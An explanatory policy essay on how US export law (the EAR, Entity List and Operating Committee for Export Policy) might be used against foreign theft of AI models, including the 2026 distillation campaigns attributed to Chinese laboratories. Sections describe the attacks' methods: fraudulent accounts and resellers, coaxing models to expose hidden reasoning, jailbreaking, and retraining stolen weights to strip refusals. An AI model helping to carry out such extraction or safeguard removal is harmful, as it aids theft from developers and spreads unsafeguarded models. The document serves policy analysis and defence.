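# US export controls and the Operating Committee for Export Policy as defences against foreign theft of AI models

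## Ways a model is stolen, and what counts as an export

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge can leave a country, usually by requiring the sender to get a licence first. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian items that also have military uses. BIS takes its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and sets out its rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review many of the licence applications. When the departments disagree about an application, it goes to an interagency committee, the Operating Committee for Export Policy.

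American AI developers and federal officials have begun to ask whether these controls can also protect AI models from foreign theft. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has often warned that foreign laboratories such as China's DeepSeek extracted abilities from its models by systematically querying them, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on an export order Anthropic received in 2026. Developers also fear theft of the model files themselves.

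### Three ways to take a model

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, a very large file of numbers set during training. Anyone who has both the weights and the architecture (the plan for how the numbers combine) can run the model. The leading American developers mostly keep their weights private and sell API access instead. A user sends a prompt over the internet, and the provider runs the model on its own servers and sends back only the answer.

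An intruder can steal a model by breaking into the developer's network and copying the weights. If he also gets the architecture, and his employer has enough chips, the employer can run the same model that the developer sells, at any volume, without paying the developer or being monitored by it. The employer can also retrain the model to remove its refusals and other safeguards, and the developer can't switch the copy off. But the weights alone don't include the training data, the code or the record of what the developer tried and gave up, so they don't show the employer how to build the next model.

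An employee or contractor with access to the weights can steal them without a break-in, by copying them to a drive or a private account. Whoever receives the copy can use it just as well as one taken by an intruder. Insiders may also have access to training code, internal reports and test results, and may remember much of what they contain. That material could be worth more than the weights to a laboratory that wants to build its own models.

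Unauthorised distillation imitates a model without transferring any part of its file. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, a standard technique that developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. It becomes unauthorised when someone does it covertly and against the provider's terms. The taker opens accounts, sends many prompts in the fields it cares about, stores the prompts and answers, and trains its own model to answer in the same way. The new model has its own weights. It imitates the original only in the fields that the prompts covered, and only as well as the taker's training allows.

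A hypothetical case helps explain the law. A laboratory in Beijing, incorporated in China and not on any US blacklist, opens thousands of accounts with an American developer under false names, with addresses in Singapore, Ohio and elsewhere. It uses the accounts to send several million prompts, mostly about programming, and trains its own model on the answers. The developer's servers and model weights stay in the United States.

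### What the EAR cover

The EAR apply mainly to "items", which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR, defines as commodities, software and technology. Software is a collection of programs fixed in a tangible medium. Technology is information, in any form, including conversation, that is necessary for the development, production, use or upkeep of an item. A commodity is any other article, material or supply, such as a chip.

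Services are not on that list. In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told two commenters that the EAR "do not control services as such". It named two exceptions, for work by Americans on missiles and on biological or chemical weapons, and for servicing an item involved in a violation. The EAR have since been extended to Americans' support for certain military-intelligence uses. This matters for API access because a developer that answers prompts closely resembles a company selling a service, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service.

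Weights are harder to classify than chips because they can be seen as either software, since they are a file that a computer runs with the help of a program, or technology, since they are information needed to operate the model. BIS classified the weights of certain models as technology in January 2025, when it added an entry for them to the Commerce Control List, its catalogue of controlled items. Each entry has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the code for weights was 4E091. The 4 stands for computers, one of ten categories on the list. The E stands for technology; the letters A to D stand for equipment, testing and production equipment, materials and software. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule that created 4E091, but in April 2026 the published EAR still contained provisions that rely on the code.

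An item without an ECCN can still be "subject to the EAR", and is then labelled EAR99. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the EAR, covers everything located in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is. It also covers foreign-made items if controlled US content exceeds a set share of their value (generally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for a few heavily restricted countries), or if they are the direct product of certain US technology, software or equipment.

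Export controls do not cover published software and technology, so a developer that posts its weights for anyone to download and pass on has generally removed them from control. In 2016 a commenter said the definition of "published" did not seem to cover material posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed, and replied that other laws deal with such cases. On the wording alone, a thief might therefore free stolen weights from export control by posting them on a public website.

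An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. Whether it needs one often depends on both the item and its destination, because the item's ECCN entry gives the reasons for control, and these determine the countries for which an exporter must apply. The end use or end user can also create a licence requirement, whatever the item. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*, the government may refuse a licence even for a product that is not on the control list if it is bound for a military use or for an organisation known to work on weapons proliferation.

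The Entity List is one of two tools BIS has for singling out an end user. It is a public list of foreign parties, and each party's entry specifies which items subject to the EAR nobody may send it without a licence. These can include EAR99 items. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, an interagency End-User Review Committee may add a party only if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

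The other tool is the "is informed" letter, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells one company that a specific transaction now needs a licence, without making a public rule. BIS can send one when, for instance, it sees an unacceptable risk that a customer is a front or shell company for a listed party. If a shipment or transmission is already under way when the notice arrives, BIS rules require the exporter to stop until it has the licence.

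### Export, reexport, deemed export, release

In its most basic sense, an export is any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, including sending a file abroad over the internet or carrying a drive abroad. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An intruder who copies model weights from a server in Virginia to one in Beijing has exported them, and if he later forwards them to Moscow, he has reexported them.

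Under the EAR, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. The term also covers any company that is neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there.

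The deemed-export rule covers source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the form that the machine executes. The classification of weights can therefore affect whether a developer needs a licence to give them to a Chinese engineer in its California office. It may need one if the weights are technology, but may not if they are software in machine-readable form.

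Most of the dispute about API access is about the word "release", which has a narrow definition. A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange technology or source code with a foreign person orally or in writing. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security stressed that the inspection must actually reveal technology or source code. A brief look at a machine, for example, may not show a visitor how to build it. "Theoretical or potential access" is not a release either, because it has not yet revealed anything.

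### The Beijing laboratory under these definitions

Parts of the case are easy. The laboratory is a foreign person, even though the accounts are under false names. The weights are unpublished software or technology located in the United States, so they are subject to the EAR. And in every exchange, the answer leaves the country.

It is much less clear that the answer is an item. Information that does not meet the definition of technology, such as a poem or an essay on the Hanseatic League, is outside the EAR, but instructions for repairing a military jet engine might meet it. According to the Harvard Law Review, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised the possibility that individual answers count as technology when they contain information necessary to develop items that the EAR already regulate. Our laboratory asked mostly about programming, so many of the answers it received contain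 source code. But everyday code is likely to be EAR99, and an unlisted civilian customer in China would not usually need a licence for it.

The government could make a bolder argument. The laboratory uses all the answers, including poems, to develop a model, and if that model is an item, the whole collection might be information for the development of an item. The argument's weak point is that the information must be "necessary" for that development, and the laboratory could have trained on something else, though with more trouble or a worse result.

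It is also unclear whether the model itself has been released. The laboratory never sees the weights, the architecture or the code, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, it is "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and its answer as a release of the model's technology. The government can reply that enough answers reveal, in usable form, what the model can do. That argument gained practical importance in June 2026, when BIS ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from two of its models.

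A smaller doubt is whether the passwords to the false accounts count as "access information" under the EAR. Someone who hands over access information knowing that it will lead to an unlicensed release needs the same authorisation as for handing over the technology itself. The glossary limits the term to information that gives access to encrypted technology or software in unencrypted form, such as decryption keys and passwords. If an insider gives an intruder the key to the encrypted store of weights, that key fits the definition exactly. The password to a customer account may not, because it only lets the user converse with the model.

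The EAR may also cover the distilled model that the laboratory built. The regulations can apply to foreign technology that is "commingled with or drawn from" controlled US technology if the US share of its value is high enough. A distilled model contains none of the original weights, but "drawn from" reasonably describes how it was made. However, only controlled US content counts towards the share, so the argument works only if the answers, or the model that produced them, are already controlled technology.

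Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist who writes on AI policy, argues in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) that export rules are awkward to apply to AI models because they assume a discrete transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another. He asks what the export is when anyone can call a model at any time: the weights, the act of running the model, or the capability.

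### The owner and the thief

Even if all these doubts were resolved in the government's favour, and BIS required a licence before the developer could answer a prompt from China, the laboratory would not apply for one. Nor would the developer, because its records show customers in Singapore and Ohio. The central difficulty in using export law against theft is that licensing depends on people asking permission. In practice, only the item's owner does so, because it has a known address, a compliance department and a business to lose.

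The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed a version of this problem in 2016, when companies were moving technical files into the cloud and wanted to know who would be liable for a break-in. Under its rule, anyone who causes a release of technology or software, to himself or to someone else, by using a password "or otherwise", needs the same authorisation as for an ordinary export to that recipient. BIS explained that the unwitting victim of a database hack is not responsible for the theft, and that the hacker is liable even if he did not know the files were controlled. The owner is liable only in special circumstances, for instance if it conspired with the hacker or put the files in the database knowing that he would take them.

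The EAR formally bind the thief, but he needs a licence only "to the same extent" as an honest exporter would. If the developer could have sent the same weights to the same recipient without a licence, the thief breaks no licence requirement by sending them there, though he may well have committed other crimes. For export law to apply to the theft, BIS must already have imposed a control on the item or the recipient, and the owner must comply with that control in its ordinary business.

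Where a control does exist, a court can fine a wilful violator up to $1 million and imprison an individual for up to 20 years under ECRA's penalty section (*§ 4819. Penalties* in the U.S. Code). A convicted person also forfeits property used in the violation, the proceeds, and any item or technology exported illegally, and can lose export privileges for up to ten years.

Commerce can impose civil penalties without a criminal trial. The maximum for each violation is $374,474 (eCFR, *§ 6.3 Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. That section has no formula for valuing a file that nobody paid for. The dollar amount dates from 2025. The White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increase because a government shutdown had left it without the price data to calculate it, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *US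 Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026).

ECRA also makes it unlawful to cause or aid a violation, or to buy, store, use or transfer an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. A company therefore commits its own offence if it runs stolen weights knowing that someone exported them without a required licence.

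That leaves four things that export law could still do about a stolen model.

1. It could make the owner withhold access. BIS would require a licence for certain users or countries, by public rule or by letter, and the developer would have to screen its customers or shut them out. Against the Beijing laboratory this works only as well as the developer can see through a false name, and honest customers bear the cost of the checks.

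2. It could punish the unlicensed transfer. This is most promising when the suspect is within reach of American courts, as an insider on a California payroll is, or a reseller of accounts with a US office. The laboratory's own staff can stay in Beijing.

3. It could cut the taker off from US goods. The End-User Review Committee does not have to find that anyone exported anything, so it could put the laboratory on the Entity List without deciding whether an answer to a prompt is an export. The laboratory would keep its distilled model, and American suppliers would need a licence to sell it chips or software.

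4. It could limit the computing power on which the stolen abilities are used. Stolen weights need chips to run on, and distillation needs chips for training the new model. A control on advanced chips by destination applies to the whole country, so BIS does not have to identify the thief at all. The obvious way round it is to rent the chips in a data centre abroad, which brings back the question of whether the EAR cover a service.

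## The 2026 distillation campaigns and the White House memorandum

In February 2026, the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic reported conduct much like that of the hypothetical Beijing laboratory in the previous section. They accused Chinese companies, by name, of covertly collecting answers from their models to train competing ones. The White House made a similar accusation in an April memorandum to federal agencies, and in July it accused one company, Moonshot AI, of copying Anthropic's most powerful model. Nearly all the public evidence comes from the accusers.

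### OpenAI on DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, became famous in early 2025 with R1, a model that rivalled some of the best American ones. OpenAI began complaining privately soon afterwards, according to Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories.

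OpenAI alleged that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions by sending requests through third parties that hid their origin. It also said DeepSeek employees had written code to query US models and collect the answers for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately reply to Reuters, whose report The News International carried.

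Code of that kind is good evidence that DeepSeek meant to distil, but weaker evidence that the answers went into any particular model. In April, Yusuf Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute went further, telling the same committee that DeepSeek had used distillation to create R1 and had described in a paper how external data improved the model. But external data can come from many sources, and a company can gather plenty of it without breaking anyone's terms.

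### Anthropic's count

Anthropic's post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) is the fullest public account. The company reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the three laboratories bought access from resellers. The resellers ran large numbers of false accounts, replaced any that Anthropic closed, and in at least one case mixed the laboratories' prompts with those of unrelated customers.

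| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | What Anthropic used to trace the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of answers; inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request data that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks with software tools; coding; data analysis; computer vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
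| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Request data, network infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the subject of OpenAI's memo, for less than one per cent. The MiniMax case is also the best documented, because Anthropic found the campaign while it was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. It did so through a network of false accounts, which an ordinary customer switching to a better model would be unlikely to use.

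Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions, and that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms. Its post describes the types of evidence but includes no logs or account records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with the accused companies and argued for export controls on chips in the same post. None of the accused companies had publicly answered the allegations when TechInformed reported them.

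Later reports suggest the practice extends beyond these three cases. Anthropic accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks, more than the other three companies combined. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against its models but did not name who was responsible.

### What the student model gains

A developer first trains a model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, until the model predicts well what comes next. The developer then refines it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts hard problems and the training process rewards successful attempts.

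Answers from a stronger model can help at each stage. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security, describes four uses:

- The taker asks the stronger model to invent exercises and solve them, and trains on the results.
- It coaxes the model into writing out its reasoning step by step. Many American developers hide this reasoning, because a student model can learn more from it than from a bare answer.
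- It has the model remove errors and duplicates from training data that it already owns.
- It uses the model as a grader in reinforcement learning. Any program can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a large piece of software still works after a rewrite in another language.

CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The research group Epoch AI put the whole fine-tuning set for DeepSeek's R1 at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that the exchanges, even divided among three companies, would exceed that set "by orders of magnitude".

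That overstates it, because an equal third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times the R1 set, and the shares were far from equal. If all exchanges were of average length, DeepSeek's 150,000 come to between 1 and 4 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data, while MiniMax's come to well over 100 billion. So MiniMax may have collected enough to make up a large part of a fine-tuning set, but DeepSeek probably did not, at least from Claude. However, Anthropic says that DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader, and a short verdict may be more useful for training than its length suggests.

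Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that nobody can steal a model wholesale by distillation, which speeds up or replaces some phases of a longer process. Anyone distilling a model still needs a base model, engineers who know how to train it, and chips. The resulting model probably lacks the original's safeguards, as Anthropic warns, because the distiller chooses prompts to collect skills and has no reason to collect refusals.

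Nobody knows how much a given Chinese model's performance depends on distillation. Measuring this would require training the same base model twice, once with the distilled answers and once without. CNAS notes that analysts have neither the base models nor the data, and that a full-scale test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in coding and science, which may be the easiest skills to distil, but a company short of chips would also work on those skills first.

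CNAS therefore argues that companies in a fiercely competitive market would not invest so much in distillation if it didn't benefit them. It adds that Epoch AI, in limited tests on public models, found that distillation improved scores on particular benchmarks. This is a fair argument that the companies gain something, but it doesn't show how much. Toner thinks it unlikely that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and her reading fits the evidence better.

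People disagree about whether distillation makes chip controls more or less effective. CNAS stresses that American servers produce the answers, which frees the distiller's own chips for other jobs. Anthropic replies, in effect, that large-scale extraction itself needs advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too. Both effects can be real. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives some support to the second. It reported in November that Moonshot expected the six-month gap between its major releases to at least double if it lost all its overseas computing.

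### Why lawful distillation looks similar

Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions. OpenAI sells its customers tools for distillation, and academics use the technique on commercial models with little objection from the developers. The covert campaigns use the same training method, but the customer hides its identity and breaks the provider's terms, usually by building a competitor.

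Neither fact is visible in a single prompt. Anthropic gives an example, similar to prompts it received, that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might write that. Anthropic became suspicious because variations aimed at the same narrow skill arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

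A provider that looks for such patterns will also flag some customers with large but innocent workloads, as Toner warned the senators. If an attacker spreads its prompts across several developers and cloud companies, each sees only part of the pattern. The companies could share what they find, but their lawyers worry that cooperation between competitors might break antitrust law.

### What NSTM-4 orders and omits

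The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy responded on 23 April 2026 with National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), addressed to the heads of federal departments and agencies. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, run by foreign entities "principally based in China". He wrote that they used proxy accounts and jailbreaking, which means prompting a model to get past its restrictions.

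Kratsios conceded that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (Defense One, 2026), but he complained that foreign companies could sell products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. He also accused them of deliberately removing security measures, according to ASIS International, and of undoing mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". He accepted ordinary distillation as a legitimate part of the industry, and he named no Chinese models, as The Decoder noted.

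The memorandum commits the administration to four things, which LatestLY's *US Flags Industrial-scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* quotes in full:

1. It will tell American AI companies about foreign distillation attempts, including the tactics and the actors.
2. It will help the companies coordinate their defences.
3. It will work with them on best practices for detecting and stopping such campaigns.
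4. It will "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

The four commitments are weak as orders to agencies, since none gives a task to a named department or sets a date. Three of them concern help for the victims, which could still be useful because a developer sees only its own traffic, while the intelligence agencies may know who is behind a reseller. The second commitment relates to the antitrust concern, but Kratsios's office can't resolve that alone. The Law Reform Institute, a policy group, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

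Other parts of the government were more specific. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn foreign counterparts about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. Government Executive (2026) reported that a presidential memorandum in June directed officials including the defence secretary and the head of the National Security Agency to work with companies on protecting advanced models from theft and copying.

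NSTM-4 contains no sanctions and names no statute under which the government might impose any. It also doesn't address the sale of advanced chips to China or the rental of chips in data centres elsewhere. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), criticises all these omissions. The institute wants the Commerce Department to consider distillation when it decides which chips may go where. It cites DeepSeek's V4 model, which the company reportedly trained in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips and which probably also relied on distillation.

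Just Security's article defends the vagueness of the fourth commitment. If the President may impose sanctions but doesn't have to, he can offer to withhold them in return for better conduct, which gives the Chinese companies a reason to bargain. This works only if they believe the threat. Zhou Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation, and that Anthropic was reporting new attempts that month. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill already before the House in April, would create a procedure for carrying out the threat.

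The administration might also have had a legal reason to hesitate to name a remedy. CNAS wrote on 2 June that BIS did not consider answering prompts over the internet to be supplying a controlled item. On that view, putting a laboratory on the Entity List might not stop an American developer from answering the laboratory's prompts. CNAS wanted the President to close this gap with an order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets him restrict dealings with foreigners once he has declared an emergency. Later that month, BIS tried to restrict API access anyway with its order to Anthropic.

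### The accusation against Moonshot

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published its weights. On 22 July Kratsios wrote on X that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build the model. He said Moonshot had developed "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models, which let it switch quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. He did not explain how the government knew this (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). He also accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips obtained abroad, whereas in April he had not linked distillation to chips.

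Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into K3, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing made this possible. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, wrote sarcastically that since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 followed on 15 July, the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days.

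His reply has two weaknesses. Fable was already in use in June, when BIS issued its order to Anthropic, so Moonshot may have had more than 15 days. Distillation also doesn't require training a model from scratch, so a company with a nearly finished model could collect answers for a few weeks and use them in the last round of fine-tuning. These points show only that the accusation is possible. Anthropic's February figures don't prove it, because they concern Moonshot's use of earlier Claude models.

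American industry was divided. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models drew on OpenAI's systems, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Moonshot ranks its own K3 below Fable and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol in overall performance. That is consistent with distillation, since a student model usually performs worse than its teacher, but it is just as consistent with hard work on fewer chips.

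China's foreign ministry had already called the April memorandum "slander", according to the news site 4o4 AI's summary of an Ars Technica report. The commerce ministry answered the July accusation at more length on 27 July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). Its spokesperson said the charges lacked evidence and legal backing, and pointed to the short interval between the two releases. The spokesperson also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models.

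The last point has some basis. Fortune (2026) reported that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so Thinking Machines did not need false accounts. The example shows that distillation is normal practice, which Kratsios had conceded, but it does not refute the complaint about deception.

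### Theft or breach of contract

Kratsios described Moonshot's conduct as "stealing proprietary U.S. technology", and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it a "heist". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" when distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property.

The case for this language rests mainly on consequences. American developers pay for the research, and a competitor gets part of the benefit for much less. Once one Chinese company has published a distilled model, others can train on it freely, so the gains spread well beyond the company that opened the false accounts. CNAS adds that the gains also reach the security services. It cites a Chinese army unit that is responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan and has worked with a company on a system that runs on DeepSeek's models. This is evidence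 that the army uses DeepSeek, but it doesn't show that anything taken from an American model improved the system.

Toner describes them as contractual violations, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that the campaigns broke their terms of service. A developer can close the account and sue for damages, but neither remedy is much use against a laboratory in Beijing that used someone else's name.

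Calling the campaigns theft also raises the question of who owns a model's answers. Several AI experts objected in July that a model's output is not under copyright (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). If they are right, copying any number of answers infringes no copyright. Critics also point out that the American developers trained their own models on other people's writing, mostly without consent or payment, and are defending lawsuits over it. The comparison is uncomfortable for the developers but not exact, because the campaigns used false identities, which reading the open internet doesn't usually require.

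Trade-secret law may offer more. Toner told the senators that distillation could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means, to the extent that it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data. A model's hidden reasoning looks more likely to qualify as a trade secret than its ordinary answers, because the developer tries to keep the reasoning secret but sells the answers to almost anyone who pays. But the law is unsettled enough that IAPS wants Congress to declare that the companies responsible have engaged in trade-secret theft. That declaration would allow sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022.

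Using false accounts is a separate wrong, and probably an easier one to prove. CNAS thinks that using fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud and violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Both offences concern how the taker gained access, so it doesn't matter who owns the answers.

Export law doesn't depend on ownership either. The End-User Review Committee can list a foreign company for conduct that no court would call theft, and it doesn't have to publish the facts it relies on. According to Just Security's article, the evidence behind an Entity List decision often includes classified intelligence, so the thin public record against Moonshot would not by itself prevent a listing.

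## The Operating Committee and the other bodies that decide export cases

A company like Moonshot goes on the Entity List only if the End-User Review Committee votes to put it there. The Operating Committee takes up licence applications when the departments that review them can't agree. Both committees draw their members from much the same departments. A department that loses in either committee can appeal to the same two higher bodies, and finally to the President.

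### Who sits on the Operating Committee

The committee used to have a much wider role. Under the Commerce Department's *Interagency Committee Consultation on Export Controls* (1971), it had members from eleven departments and agencies, including Agriculture and NASA. Almost all questions of export policy went to it first, including which goods and technical data the United States should control.

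President Clinton gave the Operating Committee a narrower role in December 1995 with the White House's *Executive Order 12981* (1995). The export control statute had expired the year before, and Clinton used emergency powers to set out how departments should handle licence applications. Under the order, the committee's only task is to review every application on which the departments disagree.

The Operating Committee's regular members are Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA's nonproliferation centre send non-voting representatives. The Commerce Secretary appoints the chair, but Commerce also has a separate representative on the committee, so the chair doesn't have to argue the department's case.

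Clinton later changed the membership twice. *Executive Order 13026* (1996) made the Justice Department a full member in cases involving certain encryption products that had moved from the military control list to the civilian one. *Executive Order 13117* (1999) removed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's vote, as the agency was merging into the State Department.

Mi-Yong Kim chaired the committee from 2015 to June 2021, then joined the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. Her article for the firm, *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* (2021), describes the committee's work. She compares the chair, a civil servant, to a neutral judge who applies the regulations to the facts. If a department thought the regulations led to the wrong result, officials expected it to get them changed rather than seek an exception in one case. The order supports part of her account, since it requires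 a department that recommends denial to cite the statute and regulation it relies on.

### The bodies above it

The Advisory Committee on Export Policy hears appeals from the Operating Committee chair's decisions. Its members are officials of about assistant-secretary rank from the same four departments, under a political appointee from Commerce. They decide by majority vote. If they split evenly, the Operating Committee chair's decision stands, according to Kim. She adds that the Advisory Committee mostly takes cases where the rules are unclear, and that its decisions guide the Operating Committee in later, similar cases.

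The next level is the Export Administration Review Board, made up of the four department heads and chaired by the Commerce Secretary. It also decides by majority vote. A department head who loses there can appeal to the President, and the order sets no deadline for the President's decision.

Each appeal takes more effort than the last. An appeal to the Advisory Committee must be made in writing by a Senate-confirmed official or someone properly acting in such a post. For an appeal to the Board or the President, the head of the department must write personally. Few officials will ask a cabinet secretary to sign a letter about a routine shipment, and Kim says that cases rarely reach the Board.

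### One application, day by day

Suppose BIS requires a licence to export the weights of frontier models, and an American developer wants to install its best model on the servers of a telecommunications company in Kuala Lumpur. Commerce, State and Energy want to approve the application. Defense wants to deny it for fear that someone will copy the weights from the data centre. The table shows the maximum time for each step if Defense never drops its objection.

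| Step | Days allowed | Day reached |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to the other departments | 9 | 9 |
| The departments recommend approval or denial; Defense recommends denial | 30 | 39 |
| The Operating Committee's chair approves the licence | 14 | 53 |
| Defense appeals to the Advisory Committee | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee votes three to one to approve | 11 | 69 |
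| The Defense Secretary appeals to the Board | 5 | 74 |
| The Board votes three to one to approve | 11 | 85 |
| The Defense Secretary appeals to the President | 5 | 90 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the section of the EAR on licence applications, had the same timetable in March 2026. A department that misses a deadline loses its chance to object. If Defense hadn't sent a reasoned recommendation by day 39, the other departments could have treated its silence as consent, and if it hadn't appealed within the five days allowed, the chair's approval would have been final.

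The developer can put its case in person at an open session of the Operating Committee, but only the departments can take the case to a higher body. If the decision is to deny the licence, BIS must tell the developer within five days and explain why, as far as national security allows. The developer then has 20 days to reply and, once the denial is final, 45 days to appeal through a separate procedure. The discussions are confidential, so the developer never learns what each department said.

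The 90 days can also last much longer than 90 days, because the clock stops for several reasons:

- The developer agrees to a delay, or takes time to answer questions. If Energy asks how the Malaysian company will guard the weights, and the developer needs six weeks to find out, those six weeks don't count.
- American officials check the customer before the licence is issued, for example by visiting the data centre.
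- The State Department asks the Malaysian government for assurances about how the customer will use the model.
- An international agreement requires the United States to consult other governments first.

Some of these have limits on their use. For instance, officials must request a check on the customer within five days of deciding they need one, and must finish analysing the result within five days. Even so, an application could take half a year without anyone breaking the order. If someone does break it, the order itself gives the applicant no right to go to court. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)* page gives the time for the chair's decision as "on average within 14 days", but the regulation allows 14 days at most.

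### When the committee votes

For a few technologies, the committee can decide by vote. *Executive Order 13020* (1996) introduced this for commercial communication satellites and technology for the hottest parts of aircraft engines that had moved from the military control list. In 2018 ECRA added a much broader category, "emerging or foundational technology". Under section 4822(c) of *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, the committee may decide disputes over such technology by majority vote.

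Whether this exception covers a frontier model depends on how the government came to control the model. ECRA sets up a separate process, with several departments and public comment, for identifying emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. AI in general is an obvious candidate, but the exception would apply much more clearly if BIS had used that process to control model weights in particular. The word "may" is also a problem, because the statute doesn't specify who chooses between a vote and a decision by the chair. BIS's published procedure doesn't mention the exception.

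The exception probably matters less than it seems to. In the Malaysian case it changes nothing, since the chair and the majority both favour approval. If State and Energy sided with Defense, the chair could ordinarily still approve the licence on day 53, but the three departments could appeal and win by three votes to one in the Advisory Committee on day 69. A vote in the Operating Committee would give them the same result 16 days earlier, without needing a senior official to sign an appeal.

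The outcome of a two-to-two vote in the Operating Committee is harder to predict, because neither the 1996 order nor the statute specifies what happens in a tie or whether the chair can cast a tie-breaking vote.

### Commerce or Defense

Commerce appoints the Operating Committee's chair and also chairs both bodies above it. Some members of Congress have suspected Commerce of using this position to overrule Defense. In 2021 the House considered an amendment that, in Kim's account, would have let a single agency's view dominate licensing decisions. Its supporters believed that Commerce routinely ignored Defense's objections and issued the licences, but the amendment failed.

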